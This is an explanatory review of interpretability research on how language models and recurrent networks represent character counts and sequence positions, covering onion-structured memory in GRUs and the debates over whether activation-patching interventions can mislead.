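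Gurnee and colleagues repeated both tests on the two-dimensional code for the space left. As before, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and replacing it with its average for a different amount of space changed the prediction.

The researchers also disrupted the count by changing the text. Attention heads in the first two layers build most of the count, using the previous newline as a starting point. One layer 0 head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line and writes a low count, between 5 and 20. After that, it writes a count of about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short or up if they are long. Other heads do the same at other distances. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

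Some of these heads also attend to the character pair "@@", which marks the start of a block in files that list changes to source code. Gurnee and colleagues thought the pair might disturb the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break, which had originally had a probability of 0.79. They then tried 180 different character pairs. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}", and they also tended to draw the counting heads' attention away from the newline.

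The "@@" result is impressive because the researchers predicted it from the behaviour of the heads. It supports their account of which heads do the counting and where the count starts, but not the claim that the count lies on a curve, since losing the starting point would disrupt a count however it was stored. Pairs such as "}}" could also make the text look like code and change the model's predictions in other ways.

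### Evidence from weights and evidence from patching

The interventions show that Haiku's line breaks depend on a six-dimensional code for the count and a two-dimensional code for the space left. They don't show how the model gets from the count to the space left. The evidence for that step is the calculation with the boundary heads' query and key matrices. That calculation depends on activations as well as weights, because the directions that went into the matrices came from probes trained on activations, and a probe's direction can differ from the one the model writes.

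The results of the weekday experiments were often compatible with both a lookup table and the angle. The evidence here is less ambiguous because a dot product with fixed matrices gives every point in the space a score, which changes gradually along the curve. Points between the averages are also normal for the model, since its count is typically off by several characters. Later layers could still sort the result into a few discrete cases.

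Gurnee and colleagues do not report an intervention on the comparison itself. One such experiment would move the count forward by ten characters only where it enters the boundary heads' queries, leaving every other component with the true count. If the twist works as described, the heads' attention to the newline should peak ten characters earlier, and the model should tend to break the line about that much sooner. A more specific test would alter a head's query matrix to change its offset. Outside researchers cannot run either experiment because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights.

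### The same curve in open models

Several teams have looked for the curve in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), by researchers at the technology company T-Tech, tested five model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so size alone did not determine success. Most of the models that did well also had a smooth, ordered curve, usually clearest in layers 3 to 6. In Llama 3.1 8B, three components accounted for 97.1 per cent of the variance among the averages. T-Tech describes its probing as correlational and did not look for boundary heads.

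*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* adds interventions in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the curve's three main components at layer 5 raised the average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. The paper also fitted a helix, using one probe for the count and two for a cosine and a sine. Removing those three directions had little effect on lines up to 150 characters, the range used for fitting, but did more harm on longer lines. Probes can therefore recover a clear helix from directions whose removal hardly affects the model's performance within the fitted range.

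The fitted helix turns once in about 155 characters, and T-Tech found nearly the same period in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. This period may depend more on the range of counts measured than on the models. Both teams measured counts up to about 150, and when T-Tech extended the range to 300, the curve didn't make another turn in those three dimensions.

The same team then trained Llama to make its activations fit an ideal helix, without training it on where line breaks belong. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training it only to make the count readable along one direction reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activation. These results suggest that the count matters but that the helix itself plays only a small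 role.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* describes the closest match to the boundary heads. Two of its three authors also worked on the Haiku study. The paper examines Llama 3.1 70B on different tasks, such as writing a sentence of exactly ten words or ending a random string at the same length as the strings before it. Three heads in layer 18 respond most strongly at different distances from the end, with overlapping ranges. For two of them, the query at each position in a string is most similar to the key for a string of about that length. The third is skewed towards longer strings, and the similarities show ringing.

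All three heads share one key matrix, so their different offsets must come from their queries. In a separate patching test, the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, and the model ended the next string at about the shorter length. This shows that the model keeps the target length at the ends of the earlier strings. As with Haiku, nobody changed the curve inside the heads to test whether its shape matters.

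In Gemma 3 4B, the visible curve and the strongest causal effect appear in different layers. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the average activations form a smooth spiral only in layers 18 to 22. In the early layers, they look like a line whose far end is so compressed that the positions there are hardly distinct. Yet interventions on the count's subspace have a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5 than in layers 18 to 22. In those later layers, switching off neurons tuned to the count only slightly reduces line-break accuracy.

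## Onion-structured memory in gated recurrent networks

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe read the character count accurately but did not reveal the shape of the representation. Csordás and colleagues found that standard probes fail altogether in some small recurrent networks, although the networks themselves read the same information almost perfectly. These networks use an onion code, which marks each token's position by the size of that token's representation.

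### One vector for the whole sequence

A recurrent network updates its single vector, the hidden state, with each new token. Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a gate controls how much each token changes the state:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here hₜ is the state after token t, uₜ is the new content, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate zₜ has one value between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A gate of 1 replaces the channel's old value with the new content, and a gate of 0 keeps the old value. The network computes both the gate and the new content from the current token and the previous state. A second gate controls how much of the previous state is used in computing the new content.

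The networks had to repeat random sequences of one to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Each network read the sequence, then a start signal, and then had to output the symbols in the same order. At each output step, it received its own previous output as input. Only its state at the end of reading carried over to the output phase, so that state had to contain the whole sequence.

They trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 channels, on a million sequences, and tested them on 5,000 new ones. A repetition counted as correct only if every symbol was right. The smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of the sequences correctly on average, those with 64 channels averaged 97 per cent, and the larger ones made almost no mistakes.

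### Peeling off the largest token

Suppose a network stores the sequence "c a b" at scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and each symbol has its own direction. The state is then 1·c + 0.1·a + 0.01·b.

| Stage | Size along a | Size along b | Size along c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the sequence | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | c |
| After c is fed back and subtracted | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | a |
| After a is fed back and subtracted | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | b |

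The output layer compares the state with the direction of every symbol and picks the strongest match, which is c. The network then receives c as input and subtracts it at scale 1, so a becomes the largest remaining symbol. Subtracting a at scale 0.1 leaves b. The method also works for repeated symbols. For "c a c", the size along c is 1.01, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.01. This is smaller than the 0.1 along a, so a comes next.

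The scales have to shrink quickly enough that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one, which a factor below 0.5 guarantees. If each scale were 0.6 times the one before, the three copies of a in "c a a a" would add up to 1.176, compared with 1 for c, and the network would output a first. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with this scheme and a factor of 0.4. It learned only the symbols' vectors and the output layer, and all five trained versions repeated their test sequences perfectly.

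A GRU can produce such scales by gradually closing its gates over the sequence. If we ignore the previous state's effect on the new content, a token's share of the final state is its own gate value multiplied by one minus the gate value of each later token. Gate values of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give shares of about 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01. If the gates stayed at 0.5, the shares would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token would have the largest share and the network would start with it instead of the first token.

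The idea of an onion structure first came from the gates. In a network with 64 channels, Csordás and colleagues saw the gates of all the channels close gradually and together. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates shut abruptly and at different positions. A channel whose gate is fully open overwrites its content at every step, so when the gate shuts, the channel keeps the last token it took in. Channels that shut at different positions therefore hold different tokens, which gives each position its own subspace.

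### Looking for a subspace for each position

They tested two hypotheses about linear subspaces before considering an onion-structured representation. Under the simpler one, each position in the sequence has its own subspace of the final state. They searched for these subspaces with a variant of distributed alignment search, the method used to locate the addition of months in Llama 3.1 8B. The search learns a rotation of the state and assigns each rotated dimension either to one position or to none. Positions can receive different numbers of dimensions, and unassigned dimensions can hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

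To test the result, they swapped the contents of some subspaces between two sequences. If the input is "f d k c" and they copy in positions 1 and 3 from "b m a h", the network should output "b d a c". Each position had a 50% chance of being swapped.

The other hypothesis was that each subspace stores a pair of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output could use these pairs by finding the one that begins with the token it has just produced and outputting the second token. The networks also handle sequences with repeated tokens, where this rule is ambiguous, so they would need another mechanism as well. Under this hypothesis, changing one token means replacing both pairs that contain it.

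### Writing a token at its own size

The intervention for an onion adds a vector to the state. To change "c a b" into "c d b" in the example above, you add 0.1·(d − a), which removes a at the second position's scale and puts d in its place. In general, the edit at position j is

h′ = h + s ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

s = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b

where e_old and e_new are vectors for the old and new symbols, and s is the scale for the position. Csordás and colleagues learned the 30 symbol vectors from scratch, separately from the ones the GRU uses for its input. They also learned g, γ, β and b, each of which has one value per channel. The exponential term γʲ is the main part of the scale, since it multiplies the symbol's size by a constant factor from one position to the next.

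The table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Channels | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the networks with 48 and 64 channels, the onion intervention usually worked and the linear interventions almost never did. The comparison isn't quite even, because the position swaps often changed several tokens at once, while the pair swaps and the onion intervention changed only one. But this extra difficulty doesn't explain the failures, because the pair swaps failed too, and any network with a separate subspace for each position would also pass the pair test.

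At 64 channels, the onion intervention has 2,176 adjustable parameters, compared with about 2,650 for the rotation and assignment in the subspace search, so it did not have more freedom to fit the data.

As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell from 87 to 21 per cent. The scale still depends on position, since s becomes g + b + j. Fixing β at 1 is hardly a restriction, because the learned symbol vectors can absorb any other slope. The control therefore mainly replaces exponential scaling with linear scaling, and the drop in accuracy is evidence that token sizes in these networks change by something like a constant factor.

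However, a linear swap copies values that the network produced while reading another sequence, whereas the onion edit adds vectors trained to produce the right output. The onion result is good evidence that such vectors control what the network repeats, but weaker evidence that the network stores tokens this way on its own.

### A code that standard probes miss

Two symbols and two positions are enough to show why a linear probe cannot read an onion. With scales of 1 and 0.1, there are four possible sequences:

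| Sequence | Size along a | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| b b | 0 | b |
| b a | 0.1 | a |
| a b | 1 | b |
| a a | 1.1 | a |

The size along b is always 1.1 minus the size along a, so it adds no information, and the states all lie on one line. A linear probe that chooses between two symbols can split this line at only one point. A split anywhere between 0.1 and 1 along a separates the first token's values. The second token alternates along the line, so no single split separates its values.

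A pure onion has linear representation but not linear accessibility, in the terms of Garg and colleagues. Its state is a sum with one vector for each combination of symbol and position. But the vectors for "a in first place" and "a in second place" point in the same direction, so a probe that responds to the second responds ten times as strongly to the first.

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state. They did the same for a second set of GRUs, which received a blank symbol instead of their own output during the repeat phase and so had no feedback to use for peeling. The table gives the share of sequences each probe recovered completely at 64 channels.

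| Probe | GRUs with feedback | GRUs without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, whole sequence at once | 1% | 89% |
| MLP, whole sequence at once | 4% | 95% |
| GRU decoder that does not see its own output | 25% | 98% |
| GRU decoder that sees its own output | 98% | 100% |
| Peeling probe | 97% | 96% |

As in the "c a b" example, the peeling probe uses a small MLP to identify the largest token, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats. The MLP first rescales what remains to a standard size, which makes the probe faster to train.

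The GRUs with feedback repeated the sequence correctly 97 per cent of the time from their final state, even though linear and MLP probes could recover almost nothing about the sequence from it. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that an encrypted file could be said to represent its contents only for someone with the key. In these GRUs, the equivalent of the key is a loop that removes each token after reading it, which a single-pass probe lacks.

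The failures depend on the probes as well as on the code. A large enough MLP could in principle do the peeling internally, so the 4 per cent reflects what this MLP learned. The decoder without feedback still recovered a quarter of the sequences, so Csordás and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that such a decoder cannot read an onion at all. It has its own memory and could keep track of the tokens it has produced, but it evidently has difficulty learning to do so.

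The peeling probe's success doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation either, because the probe did almost as well on the GRUs without feedback, where a linear probe could also decode most sequences. The ordinary probes do distinguish the two kinds of network, because they fail on the GRUs with feedback.

### The onion intervention works on large networks too

The main intervention has the same problem. At 1,024 channels, swapping one subspace per position worked every time, and the gates showed how the network keeps the positions apart. The onion intervention still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, so its success alone does not establish that a network has an onion code.

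Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention imitates the gates of the large networks. In networks of every size, the gates start open and close one after another. The formula cannot make any one channel close sharply, but it can approximate the overall pattern by giving channels different rates of decay.

This is possible because the formula covers much more than a pure onion. Suppose a state has two channels, and the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in one channel and 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in the other. A symbol with the vector (1, 1) contributes (1, 0.01) in the first position and (0.01, 1) in the third. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so position has changed the symbol's direction but not its overall size. A stricter test would use the same scale for every channel at a given position.

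The GRUs without feedback provide a partial control. Their intervention results were:

| Channels | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 6% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair | 18% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 24% | 41% | 76% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

At 64 channels, removing the feedback cut the onion intervention's success rate from 87 to 41 per cent and raised the pair swaps' from 1 to 95 per cent. So the subspace search can find linear codes in networks this small when they exist, and the onion formula doesn't fit every small network. At 1,024 channels, the onion intervention worked 98 per cent of the time without feedback, even though these networks cannot peel off tokens by feedback and have a separate subspace for every position. The control therefore doesn't show that the formula fits only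 onion codes at that size.

The case for an onion is therefore limited to the networks with 48 and 64 channels. It combines several results: the onion edit works in those networks while the subspace swaps fail, their gates close gradually in step, and only decoders that can peel recover most sequences. Networks with 128 channels are harder to classify because the pair swaps worked about half the time. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines the wider problem of what interventions through learned non-linear maps can establish.

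Lack of room cannot be the whole reason the small networks use an onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest this reason because a linear code needs a distinguishable direction for each combination of symbol and position. For 30 symbols in nine positions, that makes 270 directions (the paper says 300), while an onion needs only 30. Results by Garg and colleagues support the suggestion. They show that the number of dimensions needed to read features linearly grows roughly with the square of the number active at once, while non-linear reading needs only roughly proportional growth. But in the control, GRUs without feedback learned the task perfectly with 64 channels, and a linear probe could read most of their sequences, so a linear code does fit in 64 channels. Feedback makes the onion possible, and training then seems to favour it.

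Nobody has traced the peeling through the GRU's weights, but one could test for it by feeding back the wrong token. Suppose a network that has stored "c a b" outputs c but receives d. With an onion representation, c would remain the largest token, so the network should output c again. A network that stores pairs would search for a pair beginning with d, and a network with a subspace for each position should mostly go on to output a.

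### Rotation as well as size

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for onion-structured memory in a network trained on real language. The network is an LSTM, which keeps two state vectors instead of one. It repeats the 30,000 most frequent English words one speech sound (phoneme) at a time, and has to distinguish words like "gum" and "mug", which contain the same phonemes in a different order.

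They measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank along the word, as expected for an onion structure. In untrained networks of the same design, the change stayed about the same size, so the shrinking was learned. However, the direction of the change varied with position. For the same phoneme, it was similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones. They therefore proposed a "spiral", in which each further position both shrinks and rotates a phoneme's contribution.

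To test this, they replaced one phoneme in the state and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. The hardest replacements turned a real word into one that doesn't exist. The next table compares formulas on these replacements.

| What the position can change | Success |
|---|---|
| Only the overall size of the added vector | 63.5% |
| A straight-line scale in each channel | 65.8% |
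| The onion formula of Csordás and colleagues | 65.0% |
| Size and rotation (the spiral) | 72.9% |
| Almost anything | 78.0% |

The top row is the stricter test that the GRU experiments lacked, because the added vector has the same pattern across the channels at every position. Size alone accounts for most of the successes, and letting the direction vary adds at most 15 percentage points. The straight-line scale does as well as the onion formula, whereas a similar restriction in the GRUs reduced accuracy to 21 per cent. So this LSTM offers little evidence for exponential shrinking specifically. Separate subspaces for each position failed on all these replacements.

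Momeni and colleagues conclude that the network uses the rotation. The spiral's advantage is consistent, and its formula has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion's. But changing the initial phoneme vectors before training raised the spiral's success from 72 to 81 per cent, about as large a difference as that between the two formulas. When both the original and intended sequences were real words, the onion succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time and the spiral 99.6 per cent, so easy replacements cannot distinguish the two.

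Some of the failures have a cause other than a wrong formula. Leaving out sequences with a run of three phonemes that never occurs in the training words raised the spiral's success rate from 72 to 87 per cent. The network may be bad at producing words that aren't possible in English, even when the edit to its memory is correct.

They also narrowed down where the network reads the code by editing the LSTM's two state vectors separately. Editing only the cell state, which serves as the network's longer-term memory, worked almost as well as editing both vectors, while editing only the other one never worked.

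The results come from one trained network, and Momeni and colleagues suggest repeating the test on networks of other sizes to see whether the rotation between positions grows towards a right angle. If it does, an onion and a set of separate subspaces would be two ends of one range, which might explain why the GRUs changed from one to the other as their size increased. They also found that the change in the auditory cortex's response from one phoneme to the next shrinks along a word in human listeners. They acknowledge that these recordings cannot show whether the brain reads position from the size of that change.

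### State-space models and transformers

An onion code works for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse but not for looking up an arbitrary item, because the network has to remove the first two tokens to reach the third. Numerical precision also limits how long a sequence it can store. If each token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the ninth is about 1,500 times smaller than the first. Csordás and colleagues found that networks could learn these codes with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. They think redundant channels may make up for the lost precision.

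They suspected that onions also occur in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, but they did not test either. Large language models have to fit a very large number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, which might create a similar pressure to compress. Nobody appears to have demonstrated an onion code in either kind of model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the onion code only for the GRU.

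The closest results in state-space models are indirect. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) found that a model with too little memory for its task remembered the earliest items best. Onion-structured memory would produce this pattern because it stores later tokens at smaller magnitudes, which noise would obscure first. But other kinds of memory could also produce it, and the finding is about the model's accuracy, not the sizes of its activations.

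Two studies of Mamba found information that could be read in a single step, without peeling. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined a task in which the model sees pairs of items and must later supply the partner of a given item. Projecting the hidden state, which looked unintelligible on its own, onto the vocabulary recovered nearly the full table of pairs. Onion-structured memory would suit this task poorly because the model must look up arbitrary items.

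*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gave Mamba-2 a question that mentions the Space Needle but not Seattle. When the researchers translated the recurrent state at one layer into words, Seattle was the top result from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Neither study tested whether size encodes position.

Transformers have less need for an onion because attention can look up earlier tokens directly. An onion would survive the rescaling before each layer, though, because it depends on the relative sizes of the tokens inside the vector, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that this rescaling makes a vector's direction matter far more than its length. The peeling probe also rescales the state before each reading.

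*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested for a simpler size code in a transformer, using attention heads that attend to the marker at the start of the text. The size of these heads' output was only weakly related to a token's distance from that marker, with correlations of at most 0.31. The heads instead encoded position along a smooth curve in two fixed directions.

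## When a successful intervention misleads

An intervention can produce the predicted output even when the network stores the information differently than hypothesized, as happened with the largest GRUs. One reason is that a flexible function trained to translate activations into the steps of an algorithm can learn to compute the algorithm itself. Another is that a patch can act through a direction that has no effect in normal runs, activating a pathway the network does not otherwise use.

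### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the addition of months in Llama. The method trains an alignment map, a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Experimenters swap one variable between two runs, translate the result back into activations and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The method allows only rotations as maps, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, does not require maps to be linear.

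*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by researchers at ETH Zürich and EPFL, proves that the test becomes empty without some such restriction. A map on which every swap succeeds exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
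3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. The team proves that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models have tokens they can never output, but the team considers it realistic in practice.

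### How the proof works

An alignment map can give activations any new coordinates, as long as the change is reversible. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activations, but there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give every activation a unique value in each coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the input.

The 49 weekday problems can be numbered from 1 to 49, starting with the seven about Monday. "Two days from Monday" is problem 2, and the map turns its activation into (2, 2). "Five days from Thursday" is problem 26, and its activation becomes (26, 26). If the first coordinate is meant to hold the algorithm's variable for the starting day, copying it from the Thursday problem into the Monday problem gives (26, 2). The 26 stands for Thursday and the 2 for a duration of two days, so the algorithm predicts Saturday.

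No real problem has the coordinates (26, 2), so the map can translate them into any activation not already assigned to other coordinates. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network answer "Saturday", and the proof shows that there are more than enough such activations for all the coordinates that need one. The map uses one of them, so the swap succeeds. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer for every possible combination of swaps.

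The construction doesn't depend on how the network actually gets from Monday to Wednesday. It would work equally well if the variable were the day's place in alphabetical order, because the number 26 determines that too.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. The team therefore trained several kinds of map: selections of single neurons, rotations, and reversible networks, which are neural networks whose every step can be undone.

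A small network received two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. It was over 99 per cent accurate. When the map was a rotation, swapping the result of one comparison worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores that result. When the map was a reversible network, swaps worked almost perfectly at every layer, so the apparent location depended on the kind of map. With the most complex maps, over 80 per cent of swaps also succeeded in an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

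The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single later step. No map did better than about 50 per cent on it, which the team attributes to the limited size of the reversible network.

The other task used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Of the Pythia language models tested, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters, only those with 160 million or more learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, swaps worked 100 per cent of the time in untrained models of every size.

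An eight-layer reversible network scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. Smaller reversible networks reached a perfect score only later, and the rotations' score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The team finds it intuitive that this favours linear representations, but says it cannot justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

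The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they break the fifth assumption. A likely explanation for their scores is that an untrained transformer still carries the names forward in its activations, and a flexible map can learn which activations lead to which name. The map, rather than the model, would then have learned the task. Consistent with this explanation, few swaps worked when the team tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data.

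### Prediction as the test

Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, replies to the theorem with Harding and Icard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object carries out almost any computation.

They do not dispute the theorem, and are willing to say that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm for its task, because the map does let an experimenter control the network's answers. But they argue that not every such claim explains anything. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, rather than account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. For example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes with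 pairs of faces should also be able to handle pairs of arrows if she has learned the general rule. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to help with such predictions.

The two sides are close on this point, since the Swiss team also concludes that generalisation should play a crucial role. But Geiger and colleagues understate how easily flexible maps can succeed. They report that the Swiss team could not learn the necessary maps even with multi-layer reversible networks. The team did fail with the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of map scored 100 per cent on untrained language models.

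### Why a fixed formula is less exposed

Circles and helices are much less prone to this problem because their formulas fix in advance how the days or numbers are arranged. Only the placement of that arrangement among the activations can be adjusted. The researchers also fitted the circles and helices to the activations, not to the answers they hoped to produce. An alignment map, by contrast, is trained on the desired answer to every swap, so training can find whatever activation leads to that answer.

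A fitted formula can still match a small set of activations by chance. Engels and colleagues limited this risk by building the patched points from the formula for a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark limited it by shuffling the numbers and holding some out. The held-out numbers serve the same purpose as the unfamiliar names in the Pythia experiment, because a fit that had only memorised its examples would fail on new ones.

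The onion intervention and the search for month addition in Llama fall somewhere in between, because both restricted the form of the map but trained it on the desired outputs.

### What linear maps could miss

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, but a rotation cannot isolate one token in an onion. Researchers who use only linear maps will miss any similar codes in language models, but those who allow non-linear maps may find structure that the models do not use. This is the dilemma in the Swiss team's title.

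Geiger and colleagues state that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Their paper first appeared in August 2025, and the statement is in a revision that cites research from 2026. None of the language-model results described so far contradicts it, because the weekday circle, the number helix and the character-counting curve all lie in flat subspaces that a linear map can pick out. In small networks, Geiger and colleagues cite the onion code as a clear non-linear case. They also mention a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which seemed to represent the board non-linearly until later research found a linear representation.

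We can conclude less about language models from the statement than it might seem. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks, and the researchers in all of them assumed that linear maps would be enough. A convincing counterexample would need a non-linear map that works on inputs unlike its training examples and fails on an untrained copy of the model.

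### A patch that wakes an unused direction

Linear interventions can mislead in a different way. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a single direction can change the answer even if the patched component normally contributes nothing to it. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose the activation inside an MLP has two entries. The first is 4 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and −4 when it is about the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for both prompts. If it had another value, later layers would add that value to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome".

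An experimenter now patches from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). The Eiffel Tower activation (4, 0) has the coordinate 2.83 along v, and the Colosseum activation (−4, 0) has −2.83. The patched activation is therefore

(−4, 0) + 5.66 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 4)

| Patch | Colosseum activation afterwards | Change in the lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| First entry only | (4, 0) | 0 |
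| Second entry only | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 4) | +4 |

The diagonal works because it combines the first entry, which differs between the prompts, with the unrelated second entry, which can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The patch measures a difference along the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one. Any method that searches for a direction that changes the answer may find such a mixture.

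Removing the direction tests necessity rather than sufficiency, but it can mislead in the same way. The average activation here is (0, 0), so mean ablation along the diagonal turns the Eiffel Tower activation into (2, −2), which lowers the lead of "Paris" by 2. The experimenter might conclude that the direction is necessary, even though the component contributes nothing to the answer in a normal run.

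Choosing directions by how much the activations vary gives some protection. In this example, the main principal component is the first entry, and patching it has no effect, which is the correct result.

### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name is repeated, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to play almost no part.

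This MLP turns 3,072 values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations, three quarters of the total, don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, each trained to make the model choose the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights map to zero.

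The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed on average. A value above 100 per cent means the wrong name took the lead.

| Patch | Lead removed | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
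| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the trained direction had a large effect while the whole activation had almost none, as in the two-dimensional example. Removing the ignored part reduced that effect by about 70 per cent, but reduced the effect in the residual stream by only about 9 per cent. The residual stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation, yet Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of what the model uses, so this pattern does not always make a direction suspect.

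### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation will often lie partly in such directions. Removing that part could then make the representation look false.

They illustrate this with a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues devised. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit carries the signal. If the input is 1, patching in the third unit's value from a run with input 5 changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units instead changes the units to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

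Wu and colleagues then apply the removal test to the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1). The test removes the part that the output weights ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a patch along this remainder gives an output of 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

That figure depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula is for a vector of length one, and this remainder has a length of about 0.45. Correcting the length raises the output to 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the result worse. The suspect diagonal also gives 5 under the same treatment, because its remainder points in the same direction. The removal test therefore cannot distinguish the two in this network, which supports their general point even though the calculation does not. GPT-2's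 MLP has 768 outputs instead of one, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

They also question the GPT-2 evidence. Only 4.2 per cent of answers changed, and because the model normally gets over 90 per cent right, they interpret this as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead without changing the answer. But that example is extreme, because in GPT-2 the right name is normally about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 46.7 per cent of a typical lead would reduce this to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often contribute to one answer, so a shift of that size could matter even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

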